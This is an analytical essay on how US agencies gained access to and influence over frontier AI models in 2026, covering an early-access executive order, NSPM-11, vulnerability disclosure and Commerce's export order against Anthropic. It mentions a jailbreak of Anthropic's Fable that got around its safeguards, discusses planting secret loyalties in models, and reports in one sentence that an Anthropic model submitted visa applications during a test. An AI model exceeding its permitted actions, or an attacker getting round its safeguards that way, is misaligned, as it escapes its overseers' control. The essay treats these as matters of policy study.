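The company hands Heron over on 1 April. Axios, citing unnamed people briefed on White House meetings, reported that the framework requires secure storage and detailed logs of who uses a model. Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the final one. Axios also mentioned limits on access for "employees" but didn't make clear whose. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, thinks the term probably includes the company's own staff, in which case the company would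 lose much of its own use of Heron for a month. If "employees" means government staff, the rule protects the company.

During April the agencies study what Heron can do. The order does not state the purpose of this period. The Congressional Research Service expects agencies to examine models for offensive and defensive uses. If the agencies find that Heron will plan an attack on a power station for anyone who claims to be a student, they can ask the company to fix this before release, but the order does not let them require a fix.

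Meanwhile the company and the government agree on a bank, an electricity company and a maker of internet routers as the trusted partners. The order names two aims for this choice, secure innovation and safer critical infrastructure, but sets no criteria, no maximum number of partners and no way to resolve a disagreement.

The company gives Heron to the three partners on 1 May and needs nobody's approval to do so. It is unclear whether the government must give up its own access that day, how long the partners keep their head start, or when everyone else gets the model. Just Security raises the possibility that a company and the government might never release a model broadly. But the company would not have broken any rule in the order by publishing Heron on 10 April instead of waiting.

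### NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is addressed to agencies, not companies. It directs the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with security work to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay", and to buy from several suppliers so they don't depend on one.

The memorandum's best-known clause responds to the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a war. Agencies must ensure, through contracts "or other means", that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to disable, degrade, materially modify or prevent the use of a system their staff depend on, without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier's promise not to interfere is therefore not enough if the supplier is still able to. OpenAI, which runs and updates its own classifiers on the Pentagon's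 system, would apparently need approval for that arrangement. The memorandum does not define "materially", so it is unclear whether a small security fix needs approval.

The clause also applies to a foreign spy or dishonest engineer inside a company who wants to secretly put an altered model on a classified network, a sensible purpose that the quarrel with Anthropic tends to obscure. The agency would need to test each update to catch this, since it can approve a harmful change without recognising it.

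Agency heads must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, including subcontractors. They may end a contract for default (the supplier failed to meet its obligations) or for convenience (no fault is required). An agency that needs the supplier can grant a waiver for up to a year. Its head must report the waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require anyone to tell the public.

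The policies instruct agencies, so it is hard to tell what a company would have to do to violate them. The introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's commentary describes the target as companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. That goes further than the text of the policies, which does not require companies to permit all lawful uses. A switch that blocks a deployed model plainly gives a company the forbidden capability, but a contract term that only prohibits some use, like the reported ban on processing Americans' data with Mythos, does not. Officials who wanted to punish a company for such a term could still argue that it obstructs the rapid adoption the memorandum calls for.

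### Which clauses extend a model, and which could shape one

The memorandum lets agencies use "commercially or internally customized" AI where an ordinary commercial product does not suit their security needs or their mission. This covers a version that a company adapts, such as Claude Gov, and a model that an agency fine-tunes itself. But the clause does not oblige any company to hand over its weights, so an agency that wanted to retrain a closed model would still need the company's agreement.

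Once an agency has a customised model, other agencies may get it too. The memorandum gave the Director of National Intelligence, the Defense and Energy departments and the NSA 120 days to start "joint AI data and model exchanges" across separately secured networks. Sharing models could save much duplicated work, but it could also spread mistakes, because a model trained on one agency's wrong suspicions would reproduce them at the next agency, which might not know where they came from. Limits on use could also be lost. If the NSA promised a company not to process Americans' data with a model, an agency receiving a copy might never learn of that promise unless it was passed on with the weights.

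NSPM-11 also requires the systems that agencies adopt to be "steerable". It defines steerability as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system to pursue a given set ...". The word "internal" suggests more than writing good instructions, and it fits fine-tuning and methods that alter a model's calculations as it runs. The definition does not specify whose objectives count. Nguyen takes them to be the commander's, which makes sense for a military system because a commander needs a model that pursues the assigned goal and not one of its own.

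Someone who planted a secret loyalty in a model would use the same ability. The definition describes a technical property and does not authorize planting such loyalties. The memorandum uses it to set a standard for the agencies' own systems and to direct research, but that research could teach agencies methods that would work on any model they could reach.

The clause on help for companies could bring intelligence agencies closer to the models the public uses. It directs the NSA and others to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the companies' technology from theft. The help may include intelligence about threats, joint attempts to attack a model, security research and "assisting with personnel vetting". AI companies have good reason to want help with vetting, because they are hiring quickly and a foreign intelligence service needs only one well-placed employee to steal a model's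 weights. But vetting can reveal an employee's debts, relatives abroad and past trouble with the law. An agency that wanted its own helper inside a company would find this information useful, particularly about the few people who control training. The memorandum leaves hiring to the companies, and nothing in it permits agencies to recruit the people they help to vet.

| Provision | Effect on an agency's own copy | Effect on the public's version |
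|---|---|---|
| Early access (Executive Order 14409) | None by itself | The company may change the model after hearing the government's findings |
| Customisation | Allows changes by the company or the agency | None |
| Ban on disabling or modifying | Keeps the copy running and unchanged unless the government agrees | None |
| Steerability | Requires systems whose behaviour the agency can shape | None, unless a company adopts the resulting methods |
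| Model exchanges | Passes one agency's version to others | None |
| Partnerships and vetting | None | No power to change it, but closer contact with those who can |
| Ban on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance | Forbids some changes and uses | Forbids some changes, if an agency makes them |

No published clause gives an agency the power to shape the public's version of a model. The closest provision is the executive order's 30-day period, when officials can ask for changes to a model that millions of people may later use. Asking the company to make Heron refuse to attack power stations would be an open and probably welcome way of shaping the model. Officials could also ask for something else in the same conversation, and the public would not learn of either request unless someone disclosed it.

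The memorandum bars the security agencies from developing or using American AI to "censor free speech, embed ideological bias", or conduct unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. Unlike Biden's nine prohibitions, this rule also covers models the public uses, so an agency that secretly trained a political slant into a public chatbot would violate it. But the rule would not obviously cover secretly training a model to leave security holes in software, because that has nothing to do with ideology. An agency that persuaded a company to do the training might also claim that it had developed nothing itself.

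Both directives preserve the powers that agencies already have under other laws, so an agency may have powers that the directives don't mention. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex by 3 September 2026. Biden's memorandum had one too, so the annex is not suspicious in itself, but outsiders cannot rule out that it contains more about changing models than the public text does.

### Attack and defence in one agency

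Suppose that on 3 April the NSA uses Heron to find a flaw in a popular internet router. The Iranian navy and several hundred American hospitals use the router. If the agency tells the manufacturer, the company can fix the flaw and protect the hospitals, but the navy will probably install the fix too. If the agency keeps quiet, it can spy on the navy until someone else finds the flaw, and that might be a criminal gang.

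The NSA faced this choice long before AI. Early access makes the choice more frequent and gives the agency an interest in when others get the model. The router's manufacturer will receive Heron on 1 May and may find the flaw on its own. The agency could therefore gain from a longer testing period or a shorter list of partners, even when neither makes the public safer. Its director decides whether the procedure covers Heron, and the government helps to choose who gets the model next. The director also leads Cyber Command, which attacks foreign networks, and this adds to the conflict of interest.

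There is still a good argument for giving the NSA a large part in the tests. Judging whether a model is dangerously good at hacking takes people who know how hard real networks are to break into, and the NSA has more of them than NIST does. The agency also defends military networks, and a month's warning would help it do so. These reasons support having the NSA run the tests more than they support giving its director the final say. The president could have given that authority to a civilian official who received the NSA's results.

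The executive order's one counterweight is a clearinghouse that the Treasury must form with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate the search for software flaws and distribute repairs. The Treasury has no espionage reason to leave flaws unrepaired. But it must consult the NSA, among other agencies, and the NSA would presumably learn of some flaws before the repairs were ready. The order does not forbid the NSA from exploiting them in the meantime.

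### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The government already has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal a flaw, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process ("equities" are the competing interests of different agencies). The Obama administration established it, and the Trump administration published its charter in November 2017, as The Washington Times (2017) reported. An agency that finds a flaw that is not publicly known is supposed to submit it to a board made up of the intelligence agencies and departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security. The board considers how many people use the product, how much damage the flaw could do, how likely others are to find it, and how useful it is for spying. It then decides whether to tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw secret, and it later reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret. The NSA runs the board's secretariat.

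The harm a wrong decision could do became clear in 2016 and 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Some exploited flaws in Cisco equipment. Healey, a researcher at Columbia University who studied the case with his graduate students, concluded that under the government's own stated policy the NSA "almost certainly should have disclosed" these flaws to the manufacturers. Another tool exploited Microsoft Windows. In May 2017 attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world, including in British hospitals, and demanded payment. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many users had not installed it.

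Very little is public about how the process works today. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* states that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. Ten of these had first been considered in an earlier year and were disclosed only after reconsideration. The government did not know how many of the 39 the manufacturers had repaired. The intelligence committees of Congress are told in secret how many flaws were submitted and how many were disclosed, but the number submitted is classified. The public therefore cannot tell whether the process favours disclosure or secrecy, since 39 would be most of 45 submissions but less than a tenth of 400. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* adds that loopholes let the government exclude some flaws from review.

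A model like Heron could overwhelm such a board. If the NSA found 1,000 flaws with it in April and the board spent half an hour on each, it would need 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks. The government could let another model sort the flaws, but somebody would have to decide how that model should weigh spying against protecting hospitals. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of Cyber Command, warned of a coming argument over whether to disclose the flaws that AI finds or keep them secret, according to the unsigned bulletin *IC Technology & Surveillance* (2026).

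The spread of such models also weakens the case for secrecy. Suppose that someone else has a 1 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw each month. The probability that it is still secret after a year is 0.99¹² ≈ 0.89. If thousands of people get a model that raises the monthly chance to 20 per cent, the probability falls to 0.8¹² ≈ 0.07. Keeping the flaw secret would then give the agency a short period of spying and leave the hospitals exposed to the many others who could find it. If the board applies its own criteria, it should therefore quickly disclose many more flaws than it used to.

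One of the loopholes could matter for the executive order, because the 2017 charter allows agreements with outside partners to restrict what the government may reveal. Early access to a model comes with nondisclosure terms. If those terms covered the flaws that the NSA finds using the model, they might keep those flaws out of the ordinary review. The framework could prevent this with one sentence requiring agencies to submit every flaw they find during the 30 days.

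### Secrecy, guardrails and favouritism

In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) objects that an intelligence agency will make some of the most important judgements about AI where nobody else can examine them. She contrasts this with the approval of medicines and cars, for which the government publishes at least some of its criteria. She also notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. She somewhat overstates the legal obstacle, since the office can investigate without being mentioned in an order, but in practice outsiders can hardly question a designation they have not heard of.

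Hickok concedes that a public benchmark would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. A company could also train its model on published tasks, deliberately or by accident, and the score would no longer mean much. These are reasons to keep the tasks secret, but they don't explain why the government could not publish the names of designated models, the length of each review and the list of trusted partners once the partners have access. They apply even less to the framework, which the order did not classify. China seems unlikely to learn much from the rules on how long an American official may use an American model.

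The privacy group EPIC criticizes the memorandum, NSPM-11, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). EPIC objects that Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, and its framework of rules without putting a comparable framework in place. It also objects that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy of "American citizens", since the Constitution and privacy law protect many noncitizens too. The memorandum cannot take those rights away, but an analyst who consults it for guidance might conclude that a permanent resident's messages deserve less care than they do.

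Horowitz sees "more continuity than change" between the two presidents' memoranda. Both make human commanders responsible for what AI does. Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, told Breaking Defense that he did not see "a dramatic break" either, and he praised the emphasis on testing. They are right about the general principles, but EPIC is right about the specific rules. The rules matter more in this field because an agency can claim to have respected civil liberties far more easily than it can claim to have obeyed a ban on inferring people's emotions. Less was lost than first appears, because several of Biden's prohibitions covered only what was already illegal. NSPM-11 also ordered a new policy on AI in security systems within 90 days, which could restore some of the rules. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) defends the change, arguing that Biden's memorandum slowed adoption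 with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers.

Both left and right worry about favouritism. In The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute says the vague criteria for covered models and trusted partners give the executive "a great deal of discretion", which it could use against companies. He still calls the order an imperfect step in the right direction. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes a hypothetical in which the government names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not its Democratic counterpart. This example is far-fetched, because the order ties the choice of partners to secure innovation and critical infrastructure. An official could more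 plausibly favour one bank or security firm over another, and could more easily justify doing so.

Companies can decline to take part, which is the usual reply to such objections. Kristian Stout, in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, praises the order for treating AI as a security matter without making every model need "a federal permission slip", but fears that the review could become a form of gatekeeping that favours established companies. A company's freedom to refuse is worth less if the same government buys its products, controls its exports and can end its contracts over an undefined pattern of conduct. That freedom also does not help a hospital or small security firm that wants early access to Heron but is not invited. Without published criteria, such an organisation cannot show that officials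 passed it over unfairly.

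## How access worked in practice, June to December 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that made government review of new models voluntary and expressly imposed no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreigners use its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by switching both off for all its customers. Mythos 5 was a successor to Mythos Preview, which the NSA had been using. Fable 5 was a version for the general public in which Anthropic had blocked hacking tasks.

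### The June export order

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and covered every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. US export law can apply to people inside the country because it treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner there as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because, as Tech Policy Press points out, it could not reliably screen its users by nationality.

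Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is section 744.22 of the export regulations. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog describes the second ground as an odd choice because it concerns military-intelligence uses by users from countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela. The order also covered Canadian students and Japanese banks, and Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The essay adds that Anthropic could plausibly have relied on an exemption for widely distributed software.

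The 2018 act seems the stronger legal basis, though if read this broadly it would cover almost any new frontier model. No court appears to have tested either basis, since Anthropic complied at once and Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later.

Commerce gave no details of its concern in the letter, and Anthropic says officials offered only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, someone had jailbroken Fable, getting around its safeguards by asking it to read a codebase and fix the flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor flaws that were already known. The company says other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

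Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but it had some independent support from more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, who asked the government to lift the order. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

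The government's worry was still reasonable. In April Anthropic had thought Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, so Fable was fit for the public only as long as its safeguards held, and a small gap in them might lead to a larger one. But an order against foreigners was a poor remedy. As written, it would have cut off users such as a hospital in Toronto, while an American criminal could have kept using Fable with the same jailbreak.

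Giving officials early access for testing did not protect Anthropic either, and it lost Fable a few days after release. The company says that before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past the model's safeguards.

Accounts of what prompted the order rely partly on unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal reported that researchers at Amazon had found weaknesses in Anthropic's model. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Amazon and the government were in contact about the weaknesses before the order, and one said that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took part (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*, 2026). Amazon supplies Anthropic with servers but also develops its own models, so its warning could have been responsible, self-interested or both.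 An Amazon spokesperson said only that it is not uncommon for governments to consult the company about security risks.

Under Secretary Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, answered questions about this in Congress in July. He would neither confirm nor deny the report about Jassy. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global, but on "our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessments were the job of another part of Commerce and named CAISI, the civilian testing centre. It is still unclear who concluded that Fable was too risky for foreigners, and on what evidence.

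The order ended in two stages. After two weeks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in a letter that Bloomberg saw and Fortune (2026) quotes. The executive order uses the same phrase in its voluntary scheme. DW describes the partners Lutnick allowed as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. In June, Anthropic could not restore even American firms' access to the model without either reaching an agreement with Commerce or finding a way to block foreigners from using it.

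On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely in a letter to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable returned the next day. DW, relaying Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

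Of the events of these six months, this comes closest to an open case of the government shaping a public model. Researchers use "alignment" to mean making a model pursue the goals its makers intend, but Lutnick may have meant only that Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak. If the company did so by training Fable further, the government's pressure changed the model for every user, probably for the better. Lutnick's remark does not make clear whether officials asked for anything else. Intelligence agencies do not appear in these accounts of the talks, so Washington's new influence over Anthropic went mainly to Commerce and the White House.

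Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, another AI developer, called the order "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped the government would not use such leverage.

### The NSA loses Mythos 5

The order also cut off users inside the government. Some NSA analysts learned on 19 June that they would lose Mythos 5, according to one of the two unnamed people who spoke to DiMolfetta. The other said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements. The NSA got Mythos 5 back after the administration lifted the restrictions.

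NSA employees must be American citizens, so an order about foreign nationals did not apply to them. They probably lost access to the model because of how they had obtained it. The Economist's defence editor wrote on X, citing an American official, that the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, were allowed to use Mythos only through Project Glasswing. Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for selected organisations, started in April and grew to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. If the official was right, some of the NSA's access depended on a company programme, much as a bank's or a software firm's did, and ended when Anthropic withdrew the model.

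An agency with the weights and a contract for its own copy would have been much less likely to face such an interruption. The episode is therefore evidence that the NSA did not have that kind of access to Mythos 5, at least for these teams, but it is weak evidence because the agency's lawyers might also have told analysts to stop using a copy that still worked.

The interruption also came two weeks after NSPM-11 told agencies to prevent suppliers from disabling their systems. In this case, the government caused the supplier to do so. Buying from several companies would help the NSA in such a situation only if Commerce did not restrict all of them at once.

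The red teams' findings became a subject of speculation. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Rudd, the head of the NSA. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified certain weaknesses within hours but could not necessarily exploit them in that time. The Economist's editor reported that, according to his source, Warner had misunderstood Rudd. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to the Associated Press. Neither version comes from a neutral party, since Rudd has an interest in reassuring the public about classified networks and his agency has an interest in showing how much it needs such models.

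### Gold Eagle and the choice of partners

The White House had tried to influence who could use Mythos before any order existed. In spring it opposed Anthropic's plan to give the model to roughly 70 more companies, when about 50 organisations already had it, according to the Wall Street Journal and The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. The officials worried about security, but David Sacks, then advising Trump on AI, and others also believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Nothing on record required Anthropic to get their consent. Glasswing later expanded after weeks of work with the government and others, so the White House only delayed the expansion.

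In July the administration announced Gold Eagle, a programme for government and companies to find and counter cyber threats together. Its purpose is similar to that of the clearinghouse for software flaws, which the June executive order had told the Treasury to form. CNBC reported the same week that a new mechanism could give the White House a decisive say over which companies get the most advanced models before general release. Anthropic and OpenAI might then need government approval for the partners in their similar programmes, Glasswing and Daybreak. The Greek news site Reporter.gr, which summarises CNBC's report, adds that OpenAI had said it would respond to government requests by giving its new models only to "trusted partners".

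A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves or rejects companies' releases. The official said that cooperation was voluntary and that companies still decided when and how widely to release their models. The official was describing current practice and CNBC was describing a plan, so both could be accurate. But the denial is hard to reconcile with events in June, when Anthropic needed Lutnick's letter before it could give Mythos 5 to anyone. OpenAI did decide for itself, but it chose to do what officials had asked, so calling cooperation voluntary doesn't show that the government had little influence over releases.

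Approving partners would give the White House influence over many firms that do not make AI. A security company that gets a model a month before its rivals can find flaws in customers' systems first and advertise that it did. It would then have reason to stay on good terms with the officials who choose the partners. Sacks, who had left his White House job by then, warned of a different risk, that too much bureaucracy could lose the United States its lead. He gave the warning after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones.

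### The August framework and "all the models"

The June order called for the agencies to work with developers on the rules for early access. Yet people who spoke to Semafor said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details on the morning of 4 August, when they were due to discuss them at the White House. The White House had said the day before that the framework was complete. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes the text at the meeting as a draft, so the companies may still have had a chance to change it.

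Officials planned to keep the framework private but hold a public event later that month to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Firms that were not part of the discussions therefore had to decide whether to join a scheme whose terms they had not read. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". That description overstates what the framework did alone, since a company could still release a model without taking part. It better describes the framework combined with the June export order, because a company now had to consider what might happen if it refused.

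The White House told developers in August that the framework excluded open-weight models, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). The exclusion makes some sense, because giving a few trusted partners a model first achieves little if everyone can have it soon afterwards. But the government therefore gets no early warning of an open model that is good at hacking, even though nobody can recall such a model after release. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the meetings covered open-source models and that staff from Nvidia, whose chief executive favours such models, took part.

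On 27 August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, asked for "access to all the models" and added that "we're going to take advantage of that", Defense One reports. He also mentioned "a lot of conversations" with industry, especially the companies that make frontier models. Taken literally, his request goes well beyond the voluntary scheme, which covers only models above a certain level of hacking ability. He probably meant buying and using models as well as testing them, since he also said a human would always check that the NSA's use of them complied with the law.

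It remained unclear whether the voluntary scheme was running or which companies had joined it. Three lists show which developers were close to the government. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) names the five that had testing agreements with CAISI by May, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, names six that knew the framework's contents. The last column lists the signatories of a later safety accord that met officials in December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

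| Company | Testing agreement with CAISI, May | Knew the framework, August | Met officials as a signatory, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| Meta | Not named | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Not named | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are on all three lists and are the most likely participants in the NSA's scheme. But a company can attend a briefing and still decline to hand over a model, so the table does not show that any of them has given the NSA a model through the scheme.

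### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

At the end of September, the heads of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House. They promised strong internal controls to monitor what their models can do, internal teams to run those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to supervise the teams, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026). None of these promises gives intelligence agencies access to a model. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court.

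On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his name for AI) and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other leading members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Defense Department; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

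The official who coordinates the intelligence agencies therefore also coordinates policy towards the companies whose models those agencies want. One argument for choosing him is that foreign spies are trying to steal the model weights and he sees the intelligence about them. But a civilian chairman would have had less reason to treat early access for the agencies as an aim in itself. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, objects that appointing Clayton and Michael treats model safety as a national security matter to be handled in secret, and pushes privacy and civil rights aside.

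The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report on the risks from the president's science advisers but discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). In the same week, its leaders warned AI companies that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated. Its first case was an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test. The warning was credible without a new rule because the leaders could, between them, influence the companies' contracts and open investigations.

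Michael is to build the system through which companies report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. He also wrote the risk assessment behind Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic would therefore have to report its mistakes to an official who had already used its conduct against it. Companies that expect the same treatment may report less, or describe incidents in the mildest terms they can defend.

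A useful report of a jailbreak explains how it works, so that other companies can look for the same weakness. Until the affected company fixes it, anyone in government who reads the report could use the jailbreak from an ordinary account to get answers the company meant to refuse. There is no evidence that officials plan to do this. It would be sensible to limit who may read the reports and to keep them from staff who use the models for operations.

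Members of the force met the signatories on 3 December and set deadlines for the companies' promises, according to the White House statement reported by CNA. By 31 December 2026, each company was to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it would introduce controls to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for these controls were to be in place, and the companies would "aim" for an independent board committee to have met.

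The companies had four weeks to find an auditor, which is very little time because few firms have ever done such audits. The companies will also choose and pay the auditors themselves. The government gained some influence over the timetable, but the companies kept most of the control over who examines their models and how closely.

In the statement, officials and companies also repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption. This may well be right, but the public has to take it on trust. The NSA protects American encryption, but it also gains intelligence when foreign encryption fails. Outside cryptographers have good reason to want the evidence, because the NSA's Dual_EC_DRBG random number generator is widely believed to have contained a backdoor.

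### The civilian testing centre

The Commerce Department's testing centre had changed its name again, from CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 8 November the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who knew of the conversations and declined to be named. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

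Other parts of the report do not depend on those sources. The centre had stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress had begun asking why. The head of its parent institute, NIST, was filling in as director, because one director had lost the job within days of his appointment in April and his successor had resigned after a few months. The centre received $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

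Commerce is part of the executive branch, so the White House may lawfully tell it what to do. Some observers thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. But officials could delay or soften an inconvenient finding before anyone outside the government hears of it. A formal order to do so would create a document that Congress or an inspector general could request, while an informal order might be given by phone and leave no written record. The centre no longer publishes its findings, so readers cannot compare those from before and after the change.

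This also matters for the export order. Kessler had pointed to the centre when Congress asked who assessed the risks of frontier models. If officials justify restrictions by citing an assessor that does not publish its assessments, a company cannot easily show that the assessment was wrong, and a rival cannot learn from it how to avoid similar restrictions.

A weaker civilian centre also gives the NSA more influence over what the government believes about a model. The NSA's director already decides which models the voluntary scheme covers. A stronger CAISSI could at least have told the public when it disagreed. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, doubts that the government's testers have a clear task if the companies also hire their own evaluators. The companies can limit what those evaluators see and can stop using them.

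### Formal powers and informal pressure

The export order is the only one of these measures that legally compelled a company to do anything, and it lasted 18 days. Its influence on later choices may have been much larger. Suppose that a voluntary review delays a model by d days, and that refusing the review raises by p the probability that the government later shuts the model down for L days. If a day's delay costs as much as a day's shutdown, the company should cooperate when

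d < p × L

With a five-day delay and an 18-day shutdown, a company would give in only if p exceeded 5 ÷ 18, or about 28 per cent. But on 12 June nobody at Anthropic could know that the order would end so soon. A company that feared a 90-day shutdown would give in once p exceeded 5 ÷ 90, or about 6 per cent. An even lower p might be enough, because a shutdown does more damage per day than a delay when customers have already built the model into their work. Because the order was open-ended, it put more pressure on other companies than its actual length would suggest.

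Anthropic let the government test Fable and received the order anyway, which gives companies reason to lower their estimate of how likely cooperation is to protect them. If cooperation brings little protection, they have less reason to offer it. Officials who want voluntary testing to last would do well to promise participating companies some notice and a hearing before any recall.

Decisions made under formal powers are easier to challenge than private requests. The letter of 12 June had a date and an author and cited legal provisions, so lawyers could criticise its reasoning within weeks and members of Congress could question the official responsible. Officials published no decision about the White House's objection to 70 new users of Mythos or the request to CAISSI's staff, so nobody could challenge either in the same way. The public knows of both only through journalists' unnamed sources,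 and there may have been other requests that nobody leaked. On the day it lost Fable, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process set by statute. Such a law would increase the government's formal power over AI companies, but it could also make private requests easier to refuse, because a company could ask officials to use the legal procedure instead.

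The intelligence agencies were not the main users of either kind of power in these months. Commerce issued the order, the White House applied most of the pressure, and parts of the NSA lost access to a model as a result. But the agencies did gain a stronger position. By December the NSA's director decided which models counted as dangerous, and the Director of National Intelligence led the government's dealings with the companies that made them. No documented event involved an agency secretly changing a model that the public uses, but the agencies now had far more regular contact with the people who could make such a change if asked.

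## Access by other governments: Britain, China and Israel

American officials can pressure OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through contracts, export controls and investigations because the companies are American. Britain has no comparable developer, so its government sees the best models before release only if an American company agrees and the US government does not object. China has its own developers, and its government has wide legal powers over them. Israel's military intelligence has relied on Microsoft's servers.

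### Britain's testing institute

AISI, the British government's testing body, relies on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models in collaboration with their developers, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2025). A few months earlier, a member of Parliament had asked whether the government would give AISI statutory powers. Clark (2025) replied for the government in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems.

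Voluntary access could still be extensive. In September 2025 Anthropic said that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, in configurations it did not offer to the public. They also had internal security information and classifier data. Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Government testers therefore openly influenced the version of Claude available to the public.

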